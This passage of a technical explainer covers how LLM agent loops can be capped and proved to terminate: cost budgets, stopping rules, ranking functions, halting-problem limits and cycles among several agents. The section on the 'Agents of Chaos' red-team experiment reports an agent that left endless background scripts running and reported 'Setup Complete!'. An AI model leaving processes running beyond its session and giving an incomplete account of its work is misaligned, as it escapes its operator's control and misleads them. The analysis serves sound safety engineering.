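Liu similarly estimates a maximum cost of $0.20 for an agent with 20 steps and a price of $0.01 per call. The underlying theorem correctly multiplies the number of steps by the cost of the most expensive call, but the example's maximum is too low if $0.01 is the price of an early call. If that price covers reading the first 2,000 tokens, for example, reading 325,000 tokens at the same rate costs about $1.63, before any charge for output.

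The total also depends on what the tools return. If each step adds 10,000 tokens instead of 1,500 because the agent is reading long files, the same 20 calls use 1.94 million input tokens. Summarising the history slows the growth in cost, as does a discount for input the provider has already processed. But neither makes a given number of steps cost a fixed amount, and a single step can include several paid tool calls or start a sub-agent with its own loop.

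To enforce a real cost cap, a harness has to keep a running total and check it before each call. The agent in the first example has used 87,500 input tokens after ten calls, and the eleventh would add 17,000. If the budget is 100,000 input tokens, a harness that checks before the call refuses it, while one that checks only afterwards lets the total reach 104,500. If the budget includes output, the check must also allow for the longest reply the model could write.

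### Joining rules with "and" and "or"

Most agents have several stopping rules, and the way the developer joins them determines whether a cap has any force. Take one rule that becomes true when the tests pass, at time *T*₁, and another that becomes true after 20 steps, at time *T*₂. If both stay true from then on, the run ends at

- min(*T*₁, *T*₂) when the developer joins the rules with "or"
- max(*T*₁, *T*₂) when the developer joins them with "and"

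If the tests never pass, the "or" version stops after 20 steps and the "and" version never stops. A run with "or" is sure to end if any one of its rules is certain to take effect, while a run with "and" ends only if all of them do.

"And" is still useful for making completion stricter. A developer may want the run to end when the model signals that it has finished *and* the tests pass, *or* when the agent has taken 20 steps. The model then can't end the run while tests are failing, but the run still stops after 20 steps.

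Stopping rules need more care to combine when they can become false again after being true. Suppose one rule looks for "TASK COMPLETE" in the latest message only, and a second requires at least ten steps. If the model outputs the phrase at step 6 and never repeats it, the two rules are never true at the same time, so joining them with "and" keeps the agent running even though each was true at some point.

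### Coding agents that must keep working until a goal is met

In the coding loops that became common in 2025 and 2026, the model's signal no longer ends the run. The user states a goal that a program can check, such as "all authentication tests pass". When the model stops requesting tools, the harness runs the check. If it fails, the harness sends the model back to work with the error report:

```
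notes = ""
rounds = 0
while rounds < MAX_ROUNDS and tokens_used < BUDGET:
    run_agent(goal, notes)     # ends when the model requests no tool
    report = run_tests()
    if report shows no failures:
        return "goal met"
    notes = notes + report
    rounds = rounds + 1
return "limit reached"
```

The `while` line joins its two limits with `and` because it sets the conditions for continuing, so the loop stops as soon as either condition fails. If a developer wrote `or` instead, the loop would run until it had exceeded both limits.

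The structure is the same as Reflexion's, except that the working directory persists between rounds, so the agent can build on its earlier edits. These loops guard against a common premature stop, in which the agent announces success while a test still fails. How well a passing test shows that the task is done is a separate problem.

This protection also prevents the model from ending a hopeless run. If the goal requires a password that the agent doesn't have, the model may correctly report this after two minutes, but the harness will keep sending it back until the budget runs out. Some designs therefore add another exit that lets the agent report that it is blocked and pass the task to a person. This brings back some of the original risk, since a model may use the exit too early.

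The outer budget limits such a loop. With ten rounds of at most 20 steps each, the agent can take up to 200 steps. Restarting the agent with a short summary in each round keeps the input small. By the earlier figures, the agent reads 3.25 million tokens in ten separate runs of 20 calls, but would read 30.25 million in one continuous run of 200 calls if the context window could hold it all. The restarted agent has to reread files, which offsets some of that reduction.

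The crudest version is a shell script that relaunches the agent whenever it exits. Each launch resets the agent's step counter, as a new plan does in the archive search, so the script needs its own limit or a person ready to switch it off.

### Detecting repeated actions

Caps let a stuck agent waste everything up to the limit. A harness can try to stop it sooner by looking for repetition. It stores each call's tool name, arguments and result, and compares every new call with recent ones. If an agent requests `contract.txt` three times and gets the same text each time, the harness can end the run or insert an instruction to try something else. Reflexion used a similar hand-written rule to spot failing attempts in the household game.

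Comparing the result as well as the request prevents many false alarms. A programmer's agent may run the same test command 15 times in an hour as part of normal work, with an edit before each run. But even identical requests and results can be normal. An agent waiting for a long build may check its status ten times and receive "still running" each time.

Repetition does not prove that an agent will never stop. A deterministic program that returns to exactly the same state must repeat what it did before. An agent that repeats an action is usually in a new state, because its context now includes the earlier attempt, and randomness in the model's output may also change what it does next. Any threshold, such as three repetitions, is therefore a guess about when further attempts stop being worthwhile.

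Exact matching also misses many repetitions. An agent that alternates between `contract.txt` and `minutes.txt` never makes the same call twice in a row, so the harness has to compare sequences of calls too. A timestamp in a tool's result makes every result look new. An agent can also search for "footbridge contract date", then "date of footbridge contract", then "when was the footbridge contract signed", and a program that compares the text treats them as three different requests. LangChain's planner similarly reworded its plans in the Australian Open example.

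Comparing searches more loosely, for instance by similarity of meaning, would catch the rephrased ones. But it would also wrongly flag an agent that is sensibly narrowing a search, because small changes in wording can bring up different documents.

Some agents never repeat themselves but still make no progress. One might read a hundred different files that have nothing to do with the footbridge. Hou and colleagues exclude such "purely semantic no-progress behavior" from their search for faulty loops, because it can't be detected from source code alone. A harness can detect some of it during a run if the task supplies a measure of progress. For example, the harness could stop the coding loop when the number of failing tests has not fallen for three rounds. This would also end some runs that were about to succeed, since a programmer may have to spend several rounds rebuilding a component before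 the first test passes.

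## Can an agent loop be proved to terminate?

Repeated actions are a sign, but not proof, that a run is stuck. A proof of termination would show before the run starts that the loop will end, whatever the model outputs. No general method can decide for every program whether it terminates, but for many agent loops a proof takes only a few lines if the harness meets certain conditions.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

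The halting problem asks for a method that takes any program and any input and determines, always correctly, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no such method exists. Suppose one did, in the form of a program `halts(p, x)`. A programmer could then write:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

`contrary` can take its own code as input. If `halts` then returns true, `contrary` loops forever, and if `halts` returns false, `contrary` stops. Both answers are wrong, so no version of `halts` can be correct for every program.

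Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends this result to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs show a certain behaviour and others don't, no method can correctly sort all programs into the two groups.

For example, suppose a method could determine whether any given agent ever sends an email. To find out whether a program *P* halts, one could build an agent that runs *P* without access to email and then sends an email. The agent sends the email exactly when *P* halts, so the method would solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether an agent's code contains the word `send_email`, which a text search can answer.

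Both theorems rule out a method that works for all programs, but a proof for one particular program may still be easy, and a tool that sometimes answers "don't know" can still be useful. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) points out that a proof of termination has to rule out every infinite path, so even a thousand runs that all stopped do not prove that the next one will.

### From a finite window to unlimited memory

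The halting problem is solvable for a machine with a fixed amount of memory. *A toolbox for left-orders of low complexity* (2025) explains that such a machine has only finitely many configurations, so it must either halt or repeat one. If the machine is deterministic, repeating a configuration means it will loop forever.

The same reasoning covers a simple kind of agent. Suppose that the model always gives the same output for the same input, that the agent has no files or other outside memory, and that the harness throws away any text that no longer fits the context window. The text in the window is then the agent's whole configuration. With 100,000 possible tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, the number of different full windows is

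100,000^100,000 = 10^500,000

Shorter texts add only about one part in 100,000 to this number. An observer could run the agent and record every text. The agent must either halt or repeat a text within about 10^500,000 steps, and if it repeats a text, it will never halt.

This makes halting decidable only in principle. A computer that had checked a billion billion texts every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36. A particular agent may repeat itself after ten steps, which gives a quick answer, but this is not guaranteed.

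External memory removes even the guarantee in principle. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Google's model Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory that stores values under names. He used the pair to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves along the tape and which state comes next.

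Schuurmans chose a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, with 15 states and two symbols. He wrote one prompt for each state. The loop works as follows:

1. The harness fetches the prompt for the current state from memory and inserts the symbol at the current place on the tape.
2. The model outputs a few assignments, for example to write 0, move one place right and use prompt B next.
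3. A simple text-matching program stores these values in memory.
4. The loop repeats until the next prompt is the word "halt".

There are only 29 cases, because one of the 15 states does the same thing for both symbols. Schuurmans ran the model on all 29, with the temperature at zero, and every output was correct. This loop can therefore run any program, and a method that could determine whether any given loop of this kind stops would solve the halting problem.

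The simulation did not work with every model Schuurmans tried, and he could not get the model to handle if-then-else instructions reliably. It also requires unlimited memory.

An agent with a fixed window can still have infinitely many configurations, even without a separate memory. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) studied texts longer than the window. Their procedure adds each new output to the end of the text, while the window moves forward one token at a time and eventually reaches that output, so the text serves as unlimited memory. With a single prompt, gemini-1.5-pro-001 correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a system that can run any program.

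In ordinary decoding, each new token comes directly after the text in the window, and text that has left the window doesn't return, so the count of 10^500,000 still holds. The count no longer holds once a harness saves old text and gives it back to the model later, such as when an agent writes notes to a file and rereads them.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for a design closer to working agents. In this design, one model call decides what to do, another does it, a memory holds the results and a stop check ends the loop. For every Turing machine, the paper constructs an agent of this kind that gives the same output whenever the machine halts. If the machine halts after *n* steps, the agent makes at most *n* + 1 decisions.

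That theorem concerns models built for the purpose, and real models make mistakes. When Qiao and colleagues ran such an agent on GLM4.5-air, it failed on 216 of 1,300 arithmetic expressions. The theorem shows what some agents could compute, so it limits what a general analysis tool can do, but it doesn't show that a typical coding assistant is hard to analyse.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of security in LLM agents, claims that once an agent has external memory and recursive tool use, predicting its terminal state from an arbitrary input is "mathematically equivalent" to the halting problem. That is correct for agents with unlimited memory and no cap on their steps. But if a harness allows only 20 steps and each step is sure to end, the run is sure to end too.

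Predicting what such an agent will do in those 20 steps may still be impossible, because its actions may depend on emails that nobody has written yet. The finite-configuration argument requires a closed system, so it can't settle the behaviour of an agent that reads the web or receives messages, even though the computer it runs on has a finite disk.

### Ranking functions

To prove that one particular loop ends, a developer can look for a ranking function. This assigns a value to each state of the loop and must meet two conditions:

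- The value is a whole number and never falls below zero.
- Every pass through the loop lowers it by at least one.

A loop with a ranking function must end, because the function's value is a whole number that falls on every pass and can't go below zero. Its starting value also limits the number of passes. In the basic agent loop, `MAX_STEPS - steps` is a ranking function.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) applies the same argument to a loop between a writer and a critic. The round number rises by one each round, and a failsafe ends the loop at a set maximum. No setting can switch the failsafe off, so the proof holds even if an adversary writes the drafts. The theorem replaces an earlier claim about the drafts themselves. It guarantees that the loop ends but not that the drafts converge on a final version.

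In a less trivial case, an agent converts twelve files to a new format and may retry each one up to three times. Each file allows four attempts, so the agent makes at most 12 × 4 = 48 attempts. The ranking function is the total number of attempts left for all unfinished files. Each attempt lowers this total by one, and a successful attempt also removes any retries left for that file.

Now suppose the developer adds a reflection step in which the model reviews the work and may add files to the list:

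| Event | Attempts still available |
|---|---|
| Start, with twelve files | 48 |
| First attempt at the first file fails | 47 |
| Second attempt succeeds, leaving eleven files | 44 |
| Reflection adds one file | 48 |

The value is back where it began, so it is no longer a ranking function. The agent may still stop if the model adds no more files. But if the model adds a file each time it finishes one, the list never becomes empty, even though no file exceeds its three retries.

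A limit on additions restores the proof. If the model may add at most five files in the whole run, the developer can track the pair (additions left, attempts available) and order the pairs as a dictionary orders words, comparing the first numbers and using the second only to break ties.

Adding a file takes the agent from (5, 44) to (4, 48), which counts as lower even though the second number rises. The first number can fall only five times, and the second can only decrease between those falls, so the run must end. In this case there is also a simple limit of 17 × 4 = 68 attempts.

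A pair like this can prove that a run will end even if nobody can work out beforehand how many attempts it might need. That would be the case here if each of the five additions could bring in any number of files.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, apply this method to workflows in which a later failure can reopen a finished task. For example, a failed check on a report may send the agent back to extract the data again. Each task has a limited number of attempts, but reopening it restores them, so the number of attempts left can rise. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore put the number of repairs left first in the pair and the attempts left second. If *R* is the total number of repairs allowed and *m*ᵥ the number of attempts for task *v*, the worst case is

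(*R* + 1) × Σ *m*ᵥ

attempts. Twelve tasks with four attempts each and two repairs could thus need up to 3 × 48 = 144.

The repair limit has to cover the whole workflow. If each task has its own repair allowance and a repair also restores it, two tasks can keep reopening each other without either running out. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that termination is decidable in general for the kind of network that such repairs create. But knowing that a workflow will stop doesn't tell an operator how much work it will do first, whereas the formula gives a number before the run begins.

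### What automated provers can do

Tools that search for termination proofs have long existed for ordinary software. Theorem provers such as Lean, Rocq and ACL2 accept a recursive function (one that calls itself) only after the user or a tool has proved that it terminates. An annual competition has compared termination tools since 2004.

Finding a ranking function can take ingenuity. Medley and Manolios (2026), in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, give the example of a function on two whole numbers, *x* and *y*. It stops if *x* is negative, and otherwise it calls itself with *x* + *y* and *y* − 1. Starting from *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, *x* first rises to 6 before it falls below zero, so *x* itself is not a ranking function. The quantity

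*m*(*x*, *y*) = (*y* + 1)² + 2*x*

works, because it falls by exactly one at every call. It runs 15, 14, 13 and so on, and it can't be negative while *x* is at least zero.

Provers also break a complicated function into simpler loops. In another of Medley and Manolios's examples, a function triples *x* and doubles *y* whenever *x* is positive and smaller than *y*. If *x* is larger than *y*, the function adds one to *y*. The prover ACL2s determines that the second rule can never lead back to the first, so it can treat the two separately and needs help only with the first. That loop ends because the ratio of *x* to *y* grows by half each time, until *x* is no longer smaller than *y*.

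Language models can suggest the ranking function or loop bound that a termination proof needs. Medley and Manolios had two open-weight models propose ranking functions for the simple loops and used ACL2s to check them. The combination solved 39 per cent more problems than the best model alone and more than three times as many as ACL2s's built-in analysis. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* has a model suggest an upper limit on the number of passes through a loop, which a formal checker tests. This method proved termination for 152 of 171 benchmark programs.

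The checker matters because a model's suggestion can look right and still fail. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) gives an example of a candidate function that does not prove the program stops, because its values can be negative. A prediction that a program terminates is weaker evidence than a checked proof. Medley and Manolios report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have ranked just behind the best tool in a 2025 competition by predicting termination. But the models did not have to prove their answers, and the public problems may have been in their training data.

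In Medley and Manolios's experiments, gpt-oss-120b got stuck in a loop while looking for a ranking function. It tried the constant 3121, rejected it, tried 3122, rejected it for the same reason, and continued this way until it had filled its context window.

These tools can check a harness, but they have no usable description of what a large model will output, so the safe assumption is that it may output anything. Under that assumption, no verification tool can prove that an agent loop without a cap terminates, because the model might request a tool call at every step. A cap makes termination easy to prove, whatever the model outputs.

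### A calculus for agent loops

Liu uses a calculus called λ_A to turn the argument about caps into a general theorem. λ_A extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language whose programs consist of functions applied to values. It adds model calls, tool calls, memory and a loop with a counter, called a bounded fixpoint. λ_A is also typed, meaning that its rules check whether each part's output is the right kind of input for the next.

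The bounded fixpoint fixₙ takes a loop body *e* and a current value *v*, and it has two rules:

- fix₀ *e* *v* → *v*
- fixₙ *e* *v* → *e* (λ*x*. fixₙ₋₁ *e* *x*) *v*, for *n* > 0

The expression λ*x*. fixₙ₋₁ *e* *x* is a function that continues the loop with the counter one lower. The second rule passes this function and the current value to the body. The body can call the function to take another step or return a result without calling it. When the counter reaches zero, the first rule returns the current value unchanged. Liu calls each use of the second rule an unfolding.

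In the footbridge example, the current value is the text so far. With *n* = 3, the first unfolding adds the contract and the second adds the minutes. The model answers in the third, so the body returns without continuing.

Liu's main theorem about loops is that fixₙ *e* *v* terminates in at most *n* unfoldings, provided every model call and tool call terminates. The proof is by induction on *n*. When *n* = 0, there is nothing to unfold. When *n* is larger, the body runs once and the loop continues with *n* − 1, which by assumption takes at most *n* − 1 unfoldings, so the total is at most *n*. A ReAct agent limited to *n* steps therefore ends within *n* steps, even if the model never calls the finish tool.

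Liu's cost limit, *n* times the price *c* of the most expensive call, follows from this theorem if each unfolding makes at most one call. But a ReAct step usually makes two, one to the model and one to a tool, so the safe limit for such an agent is 2*n* × *c*. Liu counts both calls when testing the cost limit, and predicts at most 40 calls for a research agent with *n* = 20, which made 15.

Liu checked the core of the theory in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, with 42 theorems in 1,519 lines. This rules out errors in the reasoning that was checked, but it can't show that a real harness satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

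### Where the assumptions can fail

Liu's Coq version assumes that model and tool calls always return a result. Liu acknowledges that real services may not always do so, because of timeouts and rate limits. Model calls usually have a maximum output length, but a network connection can still hang.

Tool calls are the bigger problem. Many coding agents can write and run programs, and one of those programs may loop forever. The step cap then never takes effect, as with any tool call that hangs. No tool can reliably identify all such programs in advance, because that would require solving the halting problem.

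A termination proof can avoid the problem by relying on a time limit for each call. When a call reaches the limit, the harness stops waiting and gives the model an error message, whether or not the program would ever have finished. With 20 steps, two calls per step and a limit of 60 seconds per call, the calls take at most 40 minutes in total.

The number *n* also depends on the body calling the continuation at most once per unfolding. Liu states in the proof that this holds, but λ_A's rules do not enforce it. The typing rule requires only that the body turn one function into another of the same type, and a body that calls the continuation twice satisfies it.

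Consider an agent that splits its task in two and starts a copy of itself on each half, with the counter one lower. If *U*(*n*) is the number of unfoldings, then *U*(0) = 0 and

*U*(*n*) = 1 + 2*U*(*n* − 1) = 2ⁿ − 1

With *n* = 3, the agent needs 7 unfoldings instead of 3. With *n* = 20, it can need 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575.

The loop still terminates, because a tree with finitely many levels and two branches at each point is finite. But the limits on time and money no longer hold. At one cent per unfolding, the run costs up to $10,485.75 instead of $0.20. If every unfolding makes two 60-second calls, one after another, the run takes almost four years.

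In this design, *n* limits the depth of the tree instead of the total work. Agents that start sub-agents can have this problem, but a plain `while` loop doesn't, since it continues only once per pass. A single counter shared by all the copies would restore the limit of *n*.

The rule for a counter of zero creates a different problem, because a program could mistakenly treat the value it returns as the result of a finished run, as with the prepared answer in OpenAI's SDK. For example, if the footbridge agent has a cap of two steps, it reads the contract and the minutes, and then fix₀ returns the current value, which is the text of the question and both documents.

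Liu's overview of λ_A describes fix₀ as producing an error, but the formal rule and the proofs return the value unchanged. Liu's checking tool can warn before a run that an agent with a cap but no finish tool will end by "forced truncation", but the result of the run isn't labelled that way. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead give a run that has used up its budget the status HALT and reserve DONE for work that has passed an independent check.

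### When stopping depends on chance

λ_A covers only agents whose temperature is zero, so that each model call returns one fixed string. In practice, even that setting doesn't always remove randomness. Medley and Manolios report that their models' output still varied at zero temperature unless they also fixed the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The proof for a capped loop survives this, because it holds for every possible sequence of outputs.

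Without a cap, the most one can often hope for is that the agent stops with probability one. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, the agent has a chance of at least ε of stopping. The probability that it is still running after *n* steps is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero. Adding up these probabilities gives the mean number of steps:

mean ≤ 1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε

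If ε is 5 per cent, the mean is at most 20 steps. Termination with probability one is a weaker guarantee than a cap, because no fixed number of steps is certain to be enough. An endless run is conceivable, like an endless series of tails in coin tosses, but its probability is zero.

The condition has to hold at every step. It isn't enough that the agent always has some chance of stopping, because that chance may shrink as the run goes on. An agent whose context fills with failed attempts may become less and less likely to produce an answer. Suppose the chance of stopping at step *n* is 1/(*n* + 1)². The probability of surviving the first *N* steps is

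(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(*N* + 1)²) = (*N* + 2) / (2(*N* + 1))

As *N* grows, this approaches one half. Half of all runs never end, although the agent could have stopped at every single step.

If the chance of stopping at step *n* is 1/(*n* + 1) instead, the probability of continuing past step *N* is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × *N*/(*N* + 1) = 1/(*N* + 1). This approaches zero as *N* grows, so the run ends with probability one. But its mean length is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

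| Chance of stopping at step *n* | Still running after 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59.9% | 0.6% | Practically none | 20 steps |
| 1/(*n* + 1) | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | Infinite |
| 1/(*n* + 1)² | 54.5% | 50.5% | 50.0% | Infinite |

When the chance of stopping at each step is always below one and depends only on the step number, as it does here, a run ends with probability one if and only if the chances at all the steps add up to infinity.

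A simple agent with a fixed context window and no outside memory can't be certain to stop and also have an infinite mean run length. It has finitely many configurations, so either it can reach one from which it never stops, or its mean run length is finite. The chance of stopping at each step can keep shrinking towards zero only if the agent has a record that keeps growing, such as a file of notes.

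Even a finite mean length doesn't guarantee a finite mean cost, because each call also resends the text of earlier steps. Suppose the share of runs still going after *n* steps is 1/(*n* + 1)². The mean length is only about 1.64 steps, but if the *n*th call costs *n* units, the mean cost is again 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. In practice, the context window limits how large each call can get, but the example shows how a few very long runs can account for most of a bill.

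Developers can't establish ε from a log of past runs alone. Suppose the log covers only the first 100 steps of each run and fits a constant stopping chance of 5 per cent per step. From step 101 onwards, that chance may stay the same or drop to 1/(*n* + 1). The log would look the same in both cases, but the mean run length would be 20 steps in the first and infinite in the second. A cap of 100 steps would guarantee that both agents stop, and would cut off about 0.6 per cent of their runs.

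## Why can several agents keep running when each one alone would stop?

A cap of 100 steps guarantees that one agent's run ends, but not that a group of agents stops, because the end of one run can start another. The runs can then form a cycle across several agents, and each agent's counter covers only its own steps.

### Two agents that each finish after one reply

Suppose a developer connects two agents to answer the footbridge question. A researcher agent finds dates, and a checker agent comments on them. Both harnesses contain the same lines:

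```
when a message arrives from the other agent:
    reply = run_agent(message)     # ends within MAX_STEPS steps
    send reply to the other agent
```

The researcher replies "14 April 1987". The checker confirms that the minutes give the same date and thanks the researcher. The researcher's harness treats this message as a new task, so the researcher runs again and replies that it is glad to help. Each run ends after one reply, but the conversation never ends because each reply starts the other agent again.

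The loop around these lines appears only when the developer connects the two programs, so a programmer who reads just one of them won't find it. The termination proof for a single agent doesn't extend to the pair, because `MAX_STEPS - steps` falls during each run but every new message resets it to its starting value. If the agents exchange *m* messages, they take at most *m* × `MAX_STEPS` steps, and nothing limits *m*. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that accidents can arise from interactions between controllers that all work as designed, so checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

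A good model may recognise that the conversation has served its purpose, but that doesn't end the exchange if the harness forwards every reply. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a two-week experiment in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. One agent, Ash, wrote "I'm done responding" over a dozen times, yet answered whenever someone new addressed it, because it had no way to ignore a message. The harness has to provide a way to stop, such as a tool that closes the conversation without a reply.

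### An exchange that lasted nine days

The same researchers also tried to trap agents in a loop, an idea that came from a false alarm. Ash and another agent, Flux, had been answering each other on the chat service Discord, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. But a user had been prompting them every few messages, so the exchange had not been running by itself.

The researchers then made four attempts:

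1. One of them asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped.
2. Ash was to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would change the file. It handed the job to two background scripts, reported "Setup Complete!" and ended its run. Both scripts were endless loops.
3. Ash and Flux were to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, but resolved the confusion and ended the conversation after about six minutes.
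4. A researcher told both agents to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. This exchange lasted at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens at the time of writing.

The fourth attempt is the two-agent example in practice, but the agents did more than repeat pleasantries. They designed a protocol for coordinating their work, and Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. A harness designed to detect repeated messages would probably have missed the problem.

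The result is weak evidence that agents enter such loops by accident, since the researcher had told them to keep answering. But it shows that a person who doesn't own the agents can start an open-ended exchange at the owner's expense. The second attempt is more worrying in one respect, because the agent's own run ended normally while the endless part kept running.

### Four ways to connect agents

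Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, distinguish groups in which all agents rank equally from hierarchies with one or more leaders. The connections between the agents can be fixed, or they can change during the work. Four patterns are common:

| Pattern | How it works | Cycle it can create | Who can hold the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
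| Group chat | Agents share one conversation, and a manager (code or a model) picks the next speaker | Two agents keep answering each other | The manager's program, by counting all messages |
| Handoff | An agent passes the conversation to another agent and stops | Two agents keep passing it back | The program that carries out the handoffs |
| Orchestrator with sub-agents | One agent divides the task, starts other agents and collects their results | The orchestrator keeps rejecting results and starting new sub-agents | The orchestrator's harness |
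| Delegation in both directions | Any agent can give another a task and wait for the result | Agent A delegates to agent B, which delegates back to A | No single agent, unless a shared budget travels with the task |

In a group chat, a cap on each agent's messages limits the total only if the counter lasts for the whole conversation. Five agents capped at ten messages each can then send at most 50. The total has no limit if the counter restarts whenever an agent is due to speak, or if agents can keep adding new members, since each new member can send another ten. If every agent answers every message, the number of messages also multiplies, as it does when a task splits in two.

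A handoff loop can arise from two reasonable instructions. A billing agent might send any request that mentions a fault to a support agent, while the support agent sends any request that mentions a payment to billing. The two agents could then send a customer who paid for a faulty product back and forth. In OpenAI's SDK, the same run continues with the new agent after a handoff, so the original turn limit still applies. A system that starts a new run for each handoff loses that protection because the turn count restarts each time.

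The orchestrator's loop is a natural place for the limit, because all the work begins there. But the total number of steps can be much larger than the orchestrator's own step count. If the orchestrator can take 20 steps and start five sub-agents in each, and each sub-agent can take 20 steps, the sub-agents can take 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 steps. If the sub-agents can also start further agents without limit, the total has no upper bound.

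A step cap can fail to stop two agents that delegate to each other, even when no counter resets. Suppose the researcher asks an archivist agent for the date of the spring meeting, and the archivist has instructions to send questions about dates to the researcher. The harness starts a new run of the researcher, which asks the archivist again. Each run stays on its first step, waiting for the next run's result. A cap of 20 steps never takes effect because no run reaches its second step.

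### Deadlock

Instead of starting a new run of the researcher, the harness could queue the archivist's question until the researcher was free. The two agents would then be in a deadlock, each waiting for the other and neither able to run.

A deadlock uses no further tokens, while an endless exchange uses more with every message, and the two need different limits. A time limit on each wait breaks a deadlock because one agent eventually stops waiting and continues, but it doesn't end an exchange in which each reply arrives promptly. A cap on the total number of messages ends the exchange but can't break a deadlock, because deadlocked agents send no messages.

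Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, show how to rule out deadlocks in advance. A developer writes a single workflow specifying which agent sends what to whom, and a program derives each agent's part from it. The workflow language treats model calls, tool calls and human decisions as black boxes, so the proof doesn't depend on what a model outputs. Bollig and colleagues checked their results in the proof assistant Lean.

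One example has a planner, a human reviewer, an executor and an orchestrator. The planner sends its plan to the reviewer and then immediately to the executor. The orchestrator must receive the reviewer's critique before the executor's result. If it takes whichever message arrives first, it may take the result before the critique, and the workflow can no longer finish as written. In the derived program, the planner tells the orchestrator whether to expect a review, so the orchestrator waits for the critique before it takes the result.

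The guarantee also covers workflows that a model writes while the system is running. The model only has to write a valid overall workflow, and the program works out the matching sends and receives. This is more realistic than asking a model to write several programs that never block one another.

### Why freedom from deadlock doesn't make agents stop

Bollig and colleagues call a system deadlock-free if every partial run can be extended to a complete one. Deadlock-freedom doesn't guarantee that a run will ever be complete.

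In another of their examples, agent A tosses a coin each round, and as long as it shows heads, both A and agent B carry out another round. B can't see the coin, so the derived program sends B a signal in each round. The system is deadlock-free because tails would complete the run at any point, but it isn't guaranteed to stop. If the coin came up heads every time, the two agents would continue forever. The same could happen if a model decided whether the draft needed more work, instead of a coin.

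The language does make such a loop easier to limit, because every loop has one named agent that decides whether to continue. A developer can put a counter at that decision and limit all the participating agents. In the two-agent chat, neither agent controls the loop.

An endless exchange can also leave other agents waiting. Suppose a clerk agent will file the contract's date once the researcher and the checker finish their conversation. If they never finish, the clerk waits forever, but the system is not deadlocked because the other two agents are still running. Lock freedom is stronger than deadlock freedom because it requires every such wait to end eventually. *Comparing Deadlock-Free Session Typed Processes* (2015) notes that the two properties coincide when no part of the system can run forever.

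*Fair Termination of Multiparty Sessions* (2022) derives lock freedom from deadlock freedom and fair termination. A system terminates fairly if every run that never ends could have ended at infinitely many points. More programs meet this condition than ordinary termination, but it is a weak assurance for agents that behave randomly. For example, an agent with a 1/(*n* + 1)² chance of stopping at step *n* terminates fairly because it could stop at every step, yet half its runs never end.

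### A budget that travels with the task

A shared budget limits the whole group's work. The user's request starts with a fixed number of steps, and an agent that delegates a task must give up part of what it has left. When the other agent finishes, it returns whatever it hasn't used. With a budget of 100 steps, the archive search might go like this:

| Event | Researcher's budget | Archivist's budget | Steps taken so far |
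|---|---|---|---|
| The user submits the question | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| The researcher takes ten steps, the last of which delegates a task with 30 steps | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| The archivist takes 18 steps | 60 | 12 | 28 |
| The archivist returns its result and the unused steps | 72 | 0 | 28 |

The proof of termination is the same as for one agent. Every step lowers the combined budget by one, and delegation only moves budget from one agent to another. The combined budget is therefore a ranking function, and the group can take at most 100 steps, however its members are connected. If the researcher and the archivist keep delegating to each other, each delegation uses a step, so the chain can't contain more than 100 runs.

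The proof fails if an agent passes on a copy of its remaining budget instead of a share of it. The budget then limits only how deep the delegation goes, as it did for the agent that started a copy of itself on each half of its task. The proof also fails if a harness gives every incoming message a fresh budget. In the two-agent chat, each reply has to carry the remaining budget of the message it answers, so that only a new request from a person starts with a budget of 100.

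Dividing the budget in advance can waste some of it, because one sub-agent may run out just before it finds the answer while another has 20 steps left. A single shared counter avoids this, but the program has to check and reduce the counter in one operation. Otherwise, two agents acting at the same moment can both read the counter when one step is left, and both take that step.

A budget of steps or tokens also doesn't limit time. At the pace of the relay in *Agents of Chaos*, about 6,700 tokens a day, a budget of 325,000 tokens (the input of the 20-call agent in the earlier cost example) would have lasted about seven weeks. A deadline for the whole request would have ended the exchange sooner. Neither limit would have stopped the background scripts from the second attempt, because they ran outside the agent's loop. To stop them, the harness would have had to keep a list of the processes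 its agents started and end them along with the run.

When agents belong to different owners, the receiving harness may not enforce the budget included in a message. In a conversation between two agents, a limit set by either owner is enough. For example, if the researcher's harness sends no more than 50 messages in any one conversation, the exchange stops even if the checker has no limit. In a group of three or more, the remaining agents can continue after one stops.

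### How often groups of agents run on or stop early

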